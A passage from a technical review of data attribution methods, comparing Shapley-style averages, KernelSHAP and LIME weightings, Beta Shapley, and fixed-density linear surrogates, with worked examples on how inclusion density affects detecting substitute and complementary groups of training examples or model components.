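The usual definition instead picks a subset size from 0 to n − 1 with equal probability, draws a random set of that many other units, and takes the expected difference from adding unit i. Lin and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree. At a fixed p, the number of other units present has a binomial distribution. When p is uniform between 0 and 1, averaging these binomials gives each of the n sizes a probability of 1/n.

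The scores also add up. The slope of mean output against density equals the sum of the coefficients at that density, so integrating both from 0 to 1 gives

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(intact system) − f(empty system).

Game theorists call this property efficiency. In the three-unit example, A has a coefficient of 0.3 at every density, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Each B has a coefficient of 1 − p, which averages 0.5 over all densities. The three scores sum to 1.3, which is the intact system's output minus the empty system's output of zero.

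The coefficients at a single density sum to 2.3 − 2p in this example, which equals 1.3 only at p = 0.5. The match occurs there because every bᵢ(p) is a straight line when units interact only in pairs, so its average over all densities equals its value at the midpoint. The match fails when larger groups interact. For example, three substitutes jointly worth 1 score 0.25 each at p = 0.5, for a total of 0.75, while their Shapley values are 1/3 each.

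### KernelSHAP's weights

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017 to explain predictions by their input features. It estimates Shapley values with the same kind of regression, but weights the masks differently and requires the surrogate to exactly match the system's output both when every unit is missing and when no unit is missing. Faigle and Grabisch credit Charnes and colleagues with showing in 1988 that a constrained fit of this kind can produce the Shapley value.

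The weight on a mask that keeps s of n units is 1/C(n − 2, s − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a (Li and Yu, 2024, *One Sample Fits All*). There are C(n, s) masks of size s, so their total weight is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)). Faigle and Grabisch print C(n − 2, s − 1) itself, which would favour medium-sized masks instead.

The table gives the share of total weight at each mask size for ten units, excluding the empty and intact masks. The LIME columns combine LIME's sampling rules with its default kernel.

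| Units kept | Number of masks | KernelSHAP | LIME for images | LIME for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19.6% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 45 | 11.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 120 | 8.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 210 | 7.4% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 252 | 7.1% | 24.7% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 210 | 7.4% | 27.2% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 120 | 8.4% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 45 | 11.0% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| 9 | 10 | 19.6% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

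The 20 masks that keep one or nine of the ten units carry 39% of KernelSHAP's weight, and each has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's kernel instead gives more weight to masks that keep more units, with a weight of 0.98 for a mask that keeps nine and 0.02 for a mask that keeps one. KernelSHAP and image LIME both have a mean density close to one half but are fitted to very different masks, so mean density alone poorly describes a fit that mixes mask sizes.

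A regression that pools several densities gives each one influence in proportion to the variance of a mask entry, p(1 − p), so densities near 0 and 1 need large weights to count as much as the others. A researcher can equalize their influence by drawing p with a frequency proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), a scheme that Lin and colleagues set out in an appendix. Integrating over p then gives masks of size s a total weight proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), the same as in KernelSHAP. This weight is infinite for the empty and intact masks, where KernelSHAP imposes its two constraints.

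### Mixing a few inclusion rates

Lin and colleagues' main method keeps the ordinary sampling and rescales the regression variables. For each training run they draw p from a short list and keep each training example with probability p. Their "average marginal effect" is the mean of bᵢ(p) over that list. If they regressed on plain zeros and ones, the examples would be correlated with one another, since a high p makes all of them likely to be present, and densities near one half would count too much. So they replace the mask entry with

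1/(√v · p) if the example is present, and −1/(√v · (1 − p)) if it is absent,

where v is the mean of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the list. This variable averages zero at every density, which removes the correlation. With unlimited runs, each fitted coefficient equals the average marginal effect divided by √v.

They used rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for networks trained from scratch. To save time, they also fine-tuned an already trained network on each subset, which was about 14 times faster on CIFAR-10. Such a network has to unlearn the missing examples, and a few remaining examples can preserve the old behaviour, so they used lower rates for fine-tuning: 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

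As in ContextCite, the regression has an L1 penalty, so it can work with far fewer runs than units when only a few units matter. To limit false positives, Lin and colleagues add dummy variables that played no part in training and select only examples whose coefficients clearly exceed those of the dummies.

With the 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the method had a precision of 96.9% (the share of selected examples that were poisoned) and a recall of 54.4% (the share of poisoned examples it found). This required training about 12,500 networks from scratch. Fine-tuning about 18,700 networks instead raised the recall to 87.1% with similar precision. In ImageNet, the units were 5,025 groups of images, each from a single web location. The method found 78% of the poisoned groups with no false positives, using 739 fine-tuned networks.

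Lin and colleagues also tried a fixed density of 0.5 and report much worse results. The CIFAR-10 comparison is unfair because the fixed-density runs used half as many networks. The comparison on EMNIST, a handwriting dataset, is cleaner because both settings used the same number of networks. Recall there was 78.9% with mixed densities and 7.8% with the fixed density.

Averaging over densities often beat the best single density, but not always. On EMNIST, including the uninformative densities hurt. A density of p = 0.2 worked well for EMNIST and for the attack with 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but poorly for the attack with only 20, possibly because the attack needs roughly ten poisoned images to succeed. At p = 0.2, an average of ten remain out of 50, but only four out of 20. Even within the 20-image attack, the best density differed between test images. Averaging is most useful when there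 is no way to tell which density matters.

An average over four rates is close to the Shapley value only if bᵢ(p) is fairly smooth. Drawing p uniformly from the whole range would give the Shapley value, but v would be infinite, so Lin and colleagues draw p from ε to 1 − ε. For outputs between 0 and 1 that never fall as data is added, they bound the distance between the resulting scores and the Shapley values by 4ε + 2√(2ε). For ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.32, which is loose because the Shapley values sum to at most 1.

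One test of the estimator used a simulated system of 1,000 units: a three-player majority vote plus 997 units that have no effect. The output is 1 if at least two of the three voting units are present. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3, although removing any one of them from the full system doesn't change the output. When runs were scarce, the estimator's error fell faster than that of the alternatives, including KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP was slightly more accurate on a small MNIST task with many runs.

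### Tilting the average

Weighting every density equally is also a choice. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) replaces the equal weights with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters can shift weight towards either end of the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(1,1) is flat and gives the Shapley value. Beta(16,1) concentrates on small subsets, with a mean density of 1/17, and Beta(1,16) concentrates on large ones.

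Kwon and Zou favour small subsets for a statistical reason. Adding one example to a large training set changes a model's performance very little, and as the set grows, that change tends to become more variable relative to its size. They simulated this, then checked it on datasets of 200 examples with a tenth of the labels flipped. The average effects of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples differed clearly in small subsets but became indistinguishable once subsets had more than about 150 examples.

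They compared the scores on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression. The tasks included detecting flipped labels and training on a quarter of the data, choosing high-scoring examples more often. The mean densities in the table follow from the Beta parameters.

| Score | Mean density | Detecting flipped labels (mean F1) | Accuracy after training on a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.06 | 0.458 | 75.7% |
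| Beta(4,1) | 0.20 | 0.451 | 75.7% |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.411 | 74.9% |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.80 | 0.259 | 61.2% |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.94 | 0.228 | – |
| Single-removal effect | 1 | 0.178 | 56.4% |

A randomly chosen quarter gave 72.2%, so scores that relied on large subsets did worse than random selection. Scoring each example by its effect on a model trained with only one other example also did poorly, with an F1 of 0.442, slightly below that of Beta(16,1). Kwon and Zou attribute this to training failures on such small sets.

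The Shapley value did best on one task, in which Kwon and Zou deleted the lowest-scoring examples step by step and retrained. They explain that deletion starts from the full dataset, where effects in large subsets matter. By that logic, Beta(1,4) should have done even better. Probably its noise outweighed its relevance, and the Shapley value was a workable compromise between noise and relevance.

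### Credit for the total

Tilting the average sacrifices efficiency, the property that scores sum to the total value being divided. In the three-unit example, a B scores one minus the mean density, so Beta(16,1) gives each B 0.94 and the scores sum to 2.18 instead of 1.3. Kwon and Zou consider this harmless because doubling every score changes the sum without changing the ranking. That is a fair answer for finding bad labels, but the sum is essential when the scores are used to divide a fixed payment among the people who supplied the data.

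Taking the coefficients at one density and then correcting their total can give a unit the wrong credit. At p = 0.9 the example's coefficients are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8 less than the total. Sharing the shortfall equally raises A to 0.57, and multiplying all three by 2.6 raises it to 0.78. But A adds exactly 0.3 whatever else is present, so both corrections credit it with output that comes from the Bs. Shapley proved that only one score always sums to the total, gives a unit that always adds the same amount exactly that amount, treats interchangeable units alike, and adds up across outputs. The flat average is that score, which is the best argument for using it, and the argument doesn't depend on noise or on any particular application.

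The Shapley value divides credit consistently, but it need not predict the effect of any intervention of interest. A coefficient at p = 0.95 describes what a unit does when a random 5% of the other units are missing. The Shapley value instead averages over removals in which the missing share is as likely to be 2% as 98%, and hardly anyone plans to remove units that way. Efficiency guarantees a correct prediction only for removing every unit at once.

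The average also erases a distinction that scores at individual densities preserve. For k substitutes, the integral of (1 − p)^(k−1) is 1/k, and for k complements, the integral of p^(k−1) is also 1/k. Five substitutes and five complements therefore all score 0.2, even though removing one substitute from the intact system does not change the output and removing one complement lowers it by 1. Similarly, a unit that helps in sparse systems and does equal harm in full ones can score zero.

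Much of the average may come from models that barely work. Shah and colleagues found that removing 15% of the components greatly reduced the accuracy of their two ResNets, and 85% of the Shapley value's weight falls on ablations that remove more than that. The resulting component scores could be perfectly consistent and still mostly describe broken networks. The objection is weaker for training data, because networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 still classify most images correctly, and only a tenth of the weight falls on smaller subsets.

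### Many averages from one set of runs

Li and Yu's method lets researchers compute different averages without separate runs for each. For every unit and every subset size s, it stores the mean output of masks of size s that contain the unit and the mean output of masks of size s − 1 that lack it. The difference between the two means is the unit's average effect at that size. Depending on the weights, a weighted sum of these effects gives the Shapley value, any Beta Shapley value, or bᵢ(p) at any density.

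Each run updates the record of every unit, as in Wang and Jia's Banzhaf estimator. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls this maximum sample reuse. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) describes a procedure that also gives unbiased estimates of every such average, but it draws new subsets for each unit and size. With 100 units and ten draws per size for each unit, that procedure would take 200,000 runs.

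Li and Yu run every mask that keeps at most one unit or removes at most one, 2n + 2 masks in all. They draw the remaining sizes s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), which is flatter than KernelSHAP's weighting. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that the same rule, applied to every size from 1 to n − 1, is the only one that minimizes their worst-case measure of the number of runs needed to estimate the Shapley value. They also show that running each mask together with its complement, as is common with KernelSHAP, reduces the error if the product of the two outputs is positive on average.

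Storing a record for every unit and size takes memory proportional to n², about five billion numbers for CIFAR-10. Adalina needs memory proportional to n and reduces the error further by adapting to the system as runs finish, but the user has to choose one average before sampling.

Li and Yu were motivated by earlier findings that no average was best for every task, which means practitioners may want to compute several and keep whichever performs best. Their stored records can also be used to plot bᵢ(p) against p, which is more informative than any average. The curve would fall from 1 to 0 for one of five substitutes and rise from 0 to 1 for one of five complements, even though the two units have equal Shapley values. For large systems, the plot would need heavy smoothing. With 50,000 units, nearly all the masks that matter at p = 0.5 keep between 24,776 and 25,224 units, and fewer than 1%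 of Li and Yu's draws would fall in that range.

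## The case for choosing the density by group size

Averaging over densities hides the density at which a unit matters, which Ilyas and colleagues regard as useful information. They hypothesize that surrogates fitted at low densities capture the effects of large groups of training images, while those fitted at high densities capture the effects of small groups. If so, a researcher would choose the density to suit the size of the groups of interest, and rankings from two different densities could disagree and both be correct.

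Ilyas and colleagues suggest that in Feldman and Zhang's estimator, too, the fraction kept may control which kinds of relationship the scores reveal.

### Typical and atypical photographs

A typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky has many similar training images, and each gets almost no weight at a high density. At a lower density, some sampled training sets contain none of these images, so the regression can divide the group's effect among its members. Suppose that 20 training images show such planes and any one of them is enough to produce the effect. All 20 are missing from about 12% of masks at p = 0.1 and from practically none at p = 0.95.

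Ilyas and colleagues consider an atypical photograph that networks classify correctly only because of a few training images. They argue that at a low density, each sampled subset leaves out most of the training set, so the regression spreads the credit over a large group of absent images and may fail to isolate the few that matter. At a high density, the prediction fails only when some of those few are missing, so the regression gives them the weight.

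The coefficient theorem implies that an image that never affects the output gets a coefficient of zero at every density, given unlimited independent masks. A low density can therefore hide the images that matter for the atypical photograph only if there are too few runs, or if those images have less effect when most of the training set is missing. The second seems plausible, because a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 may be too weak to classify an unusual photograph whether or not that tenth includes the important images. Those images would then be complements of the rest of the training set, useful only once the network has learned the basics from it.

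### Evidence from neighbours and CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a target the label of the closest training example. They plot training points in two dimensions and shade each by its weight. Only points very close to the target have noticeable weight at high densities, while at low densities the weight spreads over a wide neighbourhood, which shows more of the overall pattern but less detail.

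A training example can change the label only if every closer example is missing. If the output is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, the coefficient of the r-th nearest example is therefore at most (1 − p)^(r−1). For the tenth nearest, this limit is 0.39 at p = 0.1, 0.002 at p = 0.5 and one billionth at p = 0.9. If the k nearest examples share the target's class and no other example does, the classifier is right as long as at least one of the k remains, so the k neighbours are exact substitutes.

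The CIFAR-10 rankings are weaker evidence. Near-duplicates that rank highly at p = 0.1 but not at p = 0.5 fit the hypothesis if they belong to a large enough group. But the opposite also happens, and Ilyas and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurs.

Ilyas and colleagues report that the number of nonzero coefficients falls as the kept fraction p rises, and they take this as a sign that high densities capture smaller groups. Part of the decline may instead come from the number of networks they trained. They trained five times as many at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.5, and more data lets a penalized regression keep smaller coefficients. This can't explain the decline between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, because they trained twice as many networks at 0.75. By the variance formula, that makes the coefficients about 1.5 times as precise if the noise is the same, which should have raised the count.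 The decline could still have a simpler cause than group size, since individual examples generally matter less in larger training sets.

### A simulation with known groups

Ilyas and colleagues built a small artificial dataset to test the hypothesis on groups of known size. It had 125 training examples, each with 150 binary features. Each feature was present in an example with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and the examples that had it formed a group. The groups overlapped because every example had many features. Each example's label was a weighted sum of its features plus random noise.

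They used ordinary linear regression as the learning algorithm, choosing the solution with the smallest weights because there were more features than examples and many solutions fit the data perfectly. They fitted the regression to each of a million random subsets of the training set and recorded its predictions for 125 held-out examples. They then fitted linear surrogates to these predictions at a range of densities, using least squares without a penalty.

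For each feature, they removed every training example that had it and measured the change in each held-out prediction. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between this change and the sum of the removed examples' coefficients, over all features of the same frequency and all held-out examples. The surrogates predicted the effects of rare features best at high densities and those of common features best at lower ones, as the hypothesis implies.

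This is the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis, but the design doesn't separate the size of a group from the size of a removal. Deleting the examples with a feature of frequency 0.1 leaves about 90% of the training set, while deleting those with a feature of frequency 0.5 leaves only half. The best density may simply be one between the full training set and the reduced one. If examples interact only in pairs, and all pairs interact equally strongly, the sum of the coefficients correctly predicts the effect of removing a share q of the examples at a density of about 1 − q/2. That density is 0.95 for the rarest features and 0.75 for the most common, which is the same ordering, even though no group of examples is special in this case.

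Sampling error was negligible in the simulation, so its results come from what the coefficients measure at each density. In an experiment with fewer runs and more noise, the density also determines whether a group member's effect can be detected.

### The easiest density for finding a group

If the residual variance σ² is the same at every density, the variance formula for m masks gives the squared ratio of a coefficient to its standard error as

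m p(1 − p) bᵢ(p)² / σ²,

so unit i is easiest to detect where p(1 − p)bᵢ(p)² is largest. In the harmonic analysis by Saunshi and colleagues, this quantity is the squared degree-one Fourier coefficient of the unit, meaning the variance in the output that the unit's own term explains.

For one of k substitutes, the coefficient is (1 − p)^(k−1), so the signal is p(1 − p)^(2k−1). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 1/p = (2k − 1)/(1 − p), and therefore

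p = 1/(2k).

For k complements, the signal is the mirror image, p^(2k−1)(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1 − 1/(2k). The last column of the table applies to both kinds of group.

| Group size k | Best p for substitutes | Best p for complements | Masks needed at p = 0.5, relative to the best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20,000 |

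The best density for substitutes keeps an average of half a member of the group per mask. For any given member, the other k − 1 are then all missing from at least 60% of masks, where keeping or removing that member can make a difference. For complements, the best density removes an average of half a member per mask.

If the near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 example were five perfect substitutes, they would be 40 times easier to detect at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.5 with equal numbers of networks. With five times as many networks at p = 0.1, they would be about 200 times easier to detect. That difference would be enough to explain why the surrogate at p = 0.5 missed them.

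The formulas assume that the group is isolated from other units, that its effect is all or nothing, and that the masks are independent. *Datamodels* instead used subsets of fixed size, and *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) gives the chance that such a subset contains both of two given examples. With 62 of 125 examples kept, the chance is 0.244, compared with 0.246 for independent masks at the same density, so the independence assumption matters little.

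Constant noise is a stronger assumption. If the noise variance is instead proportional to 1/p, because networks trained on less data are more erratic, the best density for k substitutes becomes 2/(2k + 1). This is 0.67 for a single unit, 0.40 for two, 0.18 for five and 0.10 for ten. The best density still falls with group size, but for the larger groups it is nearly twice as high as under constant noise.

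An L1 penalty also changes the best density slightly. With a penalty of fixed strength, the threshold given by Saunshi and colleagues implies that one of k substitutes can keep a nonzero coefficient under the strongest penalty when p = 1/(k + 1), or 0.17 for a group of five. If the researcher tunes the penalty in proportion to the noise in the regression, the best density returns to 1/(2k).

### Large groups that need high densities

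The table supports Ilyas and colleagues' hypothesis for substitutes but contradicts it for complements, since larger groups of complements are easier to find at higher densities. The best density therefore depends on both the number of units in a group and how many of them have to be present.

A more general formula covers both cases. Suppose that the output is 1 if at least r of the k units are present and 0 otherwise. Adding a unit then changes the output only if exactly r − 1 of the others are there, and the signal peaks at

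p = (2r − 1)/(2k).

Setting r = 1 gives the result for substitutes, and setting r = k gives the result for complements. Saunshi and colleagues analyse an intermediate case, where a network classifies a test image correctly only if it was trained on more than half of a group of related images. If the group has an odd number of images, the best density is exactly one half, however large the group is.

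The formula also fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that a density of 0.2 suited the attack with 50 poisoned images but not the one with 20. If both attacks need ten poisoned images to succeed, the best density is 0.19 for the larger attack and 0.48 for the smaller one. At p = 0.2, each poisoned image has a coefficient of about 0.14 in the larger attack and about 0.005 in the smaller one. The smaller group needs the higher density, as the hypothesis predicts, but here the reason is that it has fewer images beyond the ten it needs.

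The same reasoning may explain why some near-duplicates appear only at p = 0.5. If a network must be trained on three of five similar images before it recognizes the object, those images are easiest to find at p = 0.5.

The theory that Saunshi and colleagues developed after *Datamodels* can be used to calculate the best density for a known group, as above, but not to find out which groups a real training set contains or whether their members act as substitutes or complements.

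### How the value of an example changes with dataset size

Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much single examples contribute at different training set sizes. They define an example's value at size N as the average drop in test loss when it joins a random training set of N others. This is essentially bᵢ(p) at the density where N examples remain, with the loss on a whole test set as the output. They found that the value approximately follows

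c / Nᵃ,

where both c and the exponent a depend on the example.

They tested this with logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks on three datasets: particle physics measurements (MiniBooNE), CIFAR-10 images and IMDB film reviews. For images and reviews, the models used features from larger pretrained networks. They averaged each example's value over many random training sets at ten sizes between 100 and 1,000, and the formula explained 93% to 99% of the variation in value across examples and sizes. The most common exponents were between 1 and 1.5.

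These exponents weaken the evidence from the number of nonzero coefficients. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.75 makes the training set 7.5 times larger, which divides an example's value by 7.5 if its exponent is 1 and by about 20 if it is 1.5. This alone could make many coefficients fall below the noise, even if the groups involved stayed the same size. The comparison is loose because Ilyas and colleagues predicted margins on single images, not average loss.

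If every example had the same exponent, changing the density would rescale all the values and leave the ranking unchanged. For linear regression, Covert and colleagues derived an exponent of 2 for every example in large training sets. But the exponents they measured varied considerably, and when they plotted value against size for selected examples, many of the lines crossed.

How much this reorders a ranking depends on how much the training set size changes. If two examples have exponents of 1 and 1.5, the ratio of their values changes by a factor of 3.2 when the training set grows tenfold, but only by a factor of 1.4 when it doubles. Under this law, moving from p = 0.5 to the full training set would swap the two only if their values were within about 40% of each other. Moving from p = 0.1 to the full set could reorder many more pairs.

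Covert and colleagues tested a tenfold change in training set size. They used the fitted law to pick the 20 most valuable of 1,000 candidate examples, once for a training set of 100 and once for a training set of 1,000. Then they added each selection to random training sets of both sizes. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over 1,000 repetitions.

| How the 20 examples were chosen | CIFAR-10, added to 100 | CIFAR-10, added to 1,000 | IMDB, added to 100 | IMDB, added to 1,000 |
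|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value at size 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Predicted value at size 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| At random | 2.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, a selection made for the wrong size did about as well as a random one. The Shapley value behaved like the ranking for size 1,000, so averaging over sizes didn't produce a ranking that suited both sizes. The results for MiniBooNE were less clear. When added to 100 examples, the selection made for size 100 did better than the one made for size 1,000 (0.47 points against 0.21), but hardly better than a random one (0.44). At size 1,000, the selections made for the two sizes were practically equal.

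The exponents also fit the contrast between typical and atypical photographs. In logistic regression, examples far from the class boundary tended to lose value faster as the training set grew. Covert and colleagues suggest that every example is needed to locate the boundary when the training set is small, while mainly the examples close to it help when the set is large. So an easy, typical example would matter most at low densities, and a borderline one would keep more of its value at high densities.

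The law describes average error on a test set, though, and Covert and colleagues leave open whether one training example's influence on one prediction scales the same way. That influence probably varies more, since a few near-duplicates can determine a single prediction while barely affecting the average. The models were also small. When Covert and colleagues extrapolated beyond 2,500 examples, the predicted magnitudes became less accurate, but the predictions still correlated well with the true values.

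### When nobody knows the group sizes

A researcher has to know k to apply the 1/(2k) rule, but k is usually part of what they want to find out. k also differs between targets in the same dataset, and no single density can be best for both an image with several near-duplicates and an image with none. Ilyas and colleagues asked nine annotators per image to compare CIFAR-10 test images with their highest-scoring training images. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that at least one of these training images showed the same scene. In FMoW, about 20% of test images are within a quarter of a mile of a training image, and about 80% are within 2.6 miles.

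Group size also depends on the model, since an example that is redundant for one model may not be for another. Covert and colleagues compared the exponents of the same examples under different types of model and found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.50 for CIFAR-10 and IMDB, and close to zero for two of the three MiniBooNE comparisons.

One response is to define the groups in advance and attribute the output to whole groups. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) proposes this for very large datasets because removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model measurably. Merging five substitutes into a single unit raises the signal from at most 0.039 for one member to 0.25 at p = 0.5. But if the researcher spreads the substitutes over several groups, those groups become substitutes for one another and the problem returns.

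Another option is to report scores at several densities. Under the constant-noise formula, p = 0.1 is a good compromise for substitutes because it never requires more than 2.8 times as many masks as the best density for groups of one to ten. By symmetry, the same bound holds for complements at p = 0.9. Groups that need about half of their members require a third fit near p = 0.5. This approach works better for training data than for model components, since a classifier with 90% of its filters zeroed probably no longer works.

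Comparing a unit's scores at several densities can also suggest what kind of group it belongs to. The score of a substitute falls as p rises, while that of a complement increases. A peak in the middle suggests a threshold, and a unit without interactions would produce a flat curve. For perfect substitutes, the group size can be calculated from the score at p = 0.1 divided by the score at p = 0.5, because each additional member multiplies this ratio by 1.8. A ratio of 10.5 would point to a group of five.

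Measurements at two densities aren't enough to be sure of this. Under Covert and colleagues' scaling law, an example with an exponent between 1 and 1.5 would have a ratio between 5 and 11 without belonging to any distinct group. A measurement at p = 0.95 would distinguish the two explanations. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the scaling law predicts that the score falls by a factor of 1.9 to 2.6, whereas the score of one of five substitutes would fall by a factor of 10,000.

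Ilyas and colleagues chose among their densities by task. For example, they used p = 0.2 to sort CIFAR-10 images into visually similar clusters and p = 0.5 to look for broader patterns across the dataset. Fitting all four CIFAR-10 densities required training 3.15 million networks. Few researchers have the compute for that, but fitting several densities takes much less when a mask requires only one run of an existing model, or when the researcher can reuse runs through reweighting or Li and Yu's stored averages.

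Reporting several densities also lets a researcher pick whichever ranking looks best. With 50,000 training images and four densities, some images will score highly at one density by chance, and the largest of four noisy scores tends to overstate the true effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the densities beforehand, publishing all the scores with their standard errors, and checking surprising results on fresh masks.

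Some conclusions hold at every density tested. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* examined how regularization strength affects the linear datamodeling score, using test subsets that kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the data. The scores differed between the three fractions, but they changed with regularization strength in a similar way. Someone tuning the regularization strength could therefore use any of the three fractions, even though a ranking of individual training examples might change between them.

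## Predicting the removal of a single unit

The contribution of one photograph or one filter to the intact system is its coefficient at p = 1. Random masks cannot be used to estimate that coefficient, so researchers have to use one from a lower density and hope that the two are close.

### How large the gap can be

By the slope formula, the gap between a unit's single-removal effect and its coefficient at p is the total of its interactions over all densities from p to 1:

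bᵢ(1) − bᵢ(p) = ∫ₚ¹ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ(q) dq.

Substitutes have negative interactions, so their scores at p are too high. Complements have positive ones, so their scores are too low.

Larger groups make the error smaller for substitutes and larger for complements. At p = 0.95, one of two substitutes scores 0.05 and one of five scores about six millionths, though both should score 0. A member of a group of complements jointly worth 1 should score 1, but it scores 0.95 in a pair, 0.81 in a group of five, 0.38 in a group of twenty and 0.006 in a group of a hundred. The last score is so low because almost every mask removes at least one of the other 99 members. A score near zero at a high density therefore doesn't prove that the intact system can do without the unit.

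Opposite interactions can also cancel. If a unit has one substitute and one complement of equal strength, with interactions of −1 and +1, its coefficient equals its single-removal effect at every density.

Unless the researcher assumes something about interactions, p has to be extremely close to 1. Even if masks remove one unit each on average, so that p = 1 − 1/n, the units other than the one being scored are all present in only about 37% of masks. With m masks, each unit is removed about m/n times, so the researcher needs at least n masks to remove every unit about once. Removing the units one at a time takes the same number of runs and leaves no gap. Random masks save runs only if the interactions are weak enough for a lower p to be safe.

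### The constant that fixed-size masks leave open

Datamodels and COAR have a further problem, even in a system without interactions. Their masks all remove the same number of units, so they determine only the differences between coefficients. An error in the constant that all the coefficients share therefore shifts the predicted effect of removing any single unit by the same amount.

Suppose that every mask in the three-unit example keeps exactly two units. The output is 1.3 without B1, 1.3 without B2 and 1.0 without A. A linear model fits these outputs perfectly for any number w if its coefficients are w for each B and w + 0.3 for A, and its intercept is 1 − 2w. The correct value is w = 0. With w = −0.1 the fit is just as good, but the scores imply that removing a B would raise the output by 0.1. This error is possible because no mask keeps all three units, so the fit doesn't use the output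 of the intact system. The interaction gap plays no part, since every mask removes only one unit.

Something other than the data has to select the constant:

- An L1 penalty makes the sum of the absolute coefficients as small as possible, which puts their median at zero (provided that it leaves the intercept alone).
- A penalty on squared coefficients puts their mean at zero.
- Without a penalty, an iterative solver that first subtracts the mean from each mask entry and starts from coefficients of zero also returns coefficients with a mean of zero.

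In the example, a weak L1 penalty happens to give the right answer, because two of the three units have a single-removal effect of zero. The L1 penalty does badly when most units matter. If three units each add 1 to the output and every mask keeps two of them, the output is always 2. The penalized fit then has an intercept of 2 and three coefficients of zero, although removing any one unit from the intact system lowers the output by 1.

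For training data, the constant is probably tiny compared with the highest scores. The correct coefficients add up to the slope of mean output against density. CIFAR-10 accuracy rises by 1.23 percentage points between 75% and 100% of the data, a slope of about 4.9 points, averaging 0.0001 points for each of the 50,000 images. An error of that size would be negligible for the most influential images, but it could be as large as the whole effect of a typical image.

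One extra measurement is enough to set the constant. The researcher measures the intact system's output, subtracts the surrogate's prediction of it, and divides the difference by n − k, the number of units missing from each mask. Adding the result to every coefficient makes the surrogate exact for the intact system. In the example, this gives w = 0 whatever the solver returned. The correction is less exact at lower densities because it uses the average slope between p and 1 instead of the slope at 1. Keeping each unit independently with probability p also solves the problem, because the number of units kept varies from mask to mask.

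### Why correlation misses the error

If every test mask keeps the same number of units, adding the same error to every unit's coefficient shifts all the predictions equally, so their correlation with the true outputs doesn't change. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the more general result that, over random removals of one fixed size, the correlation between two linear predictors equals the Pearson correlation between their coefficients. This correlation doesn't depend on how many units are removed.

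Testing at several fractions doesn't reveal errors in the predicted mean if the researcher computes a separate correlation for each fraction, as Shah and colleagues did for COAR. A surrogate whose coefficients average zero predicts the same mean output however many components are missing, yet it could still have an excellent correlation at every fraction. To detect the error, the researcher would have to pool masks of different sizes or compare the predicted and actual means.

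Chen and colleagues study scores obtained by differentiating through the training run, so the scores have no free constant. They report that the scores average close to zero for each prediction, and that subtracting the average hardly affects the correlation. This is somewhat reassuring about penalties that force the mean or median to zero, but an average that is small compared with the spread of the scores can still add up to a large effect over thousands of images.

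### Removing images with zero weight

Ilyas and colleagues ran a check that is directly relevant to the constant. They took surrogates fitted at p = 0.5 and picked random CIFAR-10 training images with a coefficient of exactly zero. They then removed between 20 and 2,560 of these images and retrained, averaging over 20 networks for each removal to reduce noise. The target image's margin changed negligibly in every case.

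Removing large groups is a sensitive test because an error shared by every image adds up. If every zero should have been 0.001, removing 2,560 images would have lowered the margin by about 2.6. The L1 penalty therefore seems to have set the constant well for these targets.

The check is weaker evidence about any single image, because the effects of helpful and harmful images can cancel out within a group. It could also have missed images that substitute for one another, because a random draw of 2,560 images removes only about a twentieth of the training set and would usually leave several of the substitutes in place. Ilyas and colleagues also did not test single removals among the images with large coefficients. The smallest set of those they removed had ten images.

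### Components of language models

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on removals smaller than those used to fit its scores. They removed 2.5% of the components when fitting scores for GPT-2 on short synthetic stories and for Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs on new masks.

| Model | Examples scored | 5% removed | 2.5% removed (as in the fit) | 1% removed | Components missing at 1% |
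|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 | about 645 |
| Phi-2 | 500 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | about 556 |

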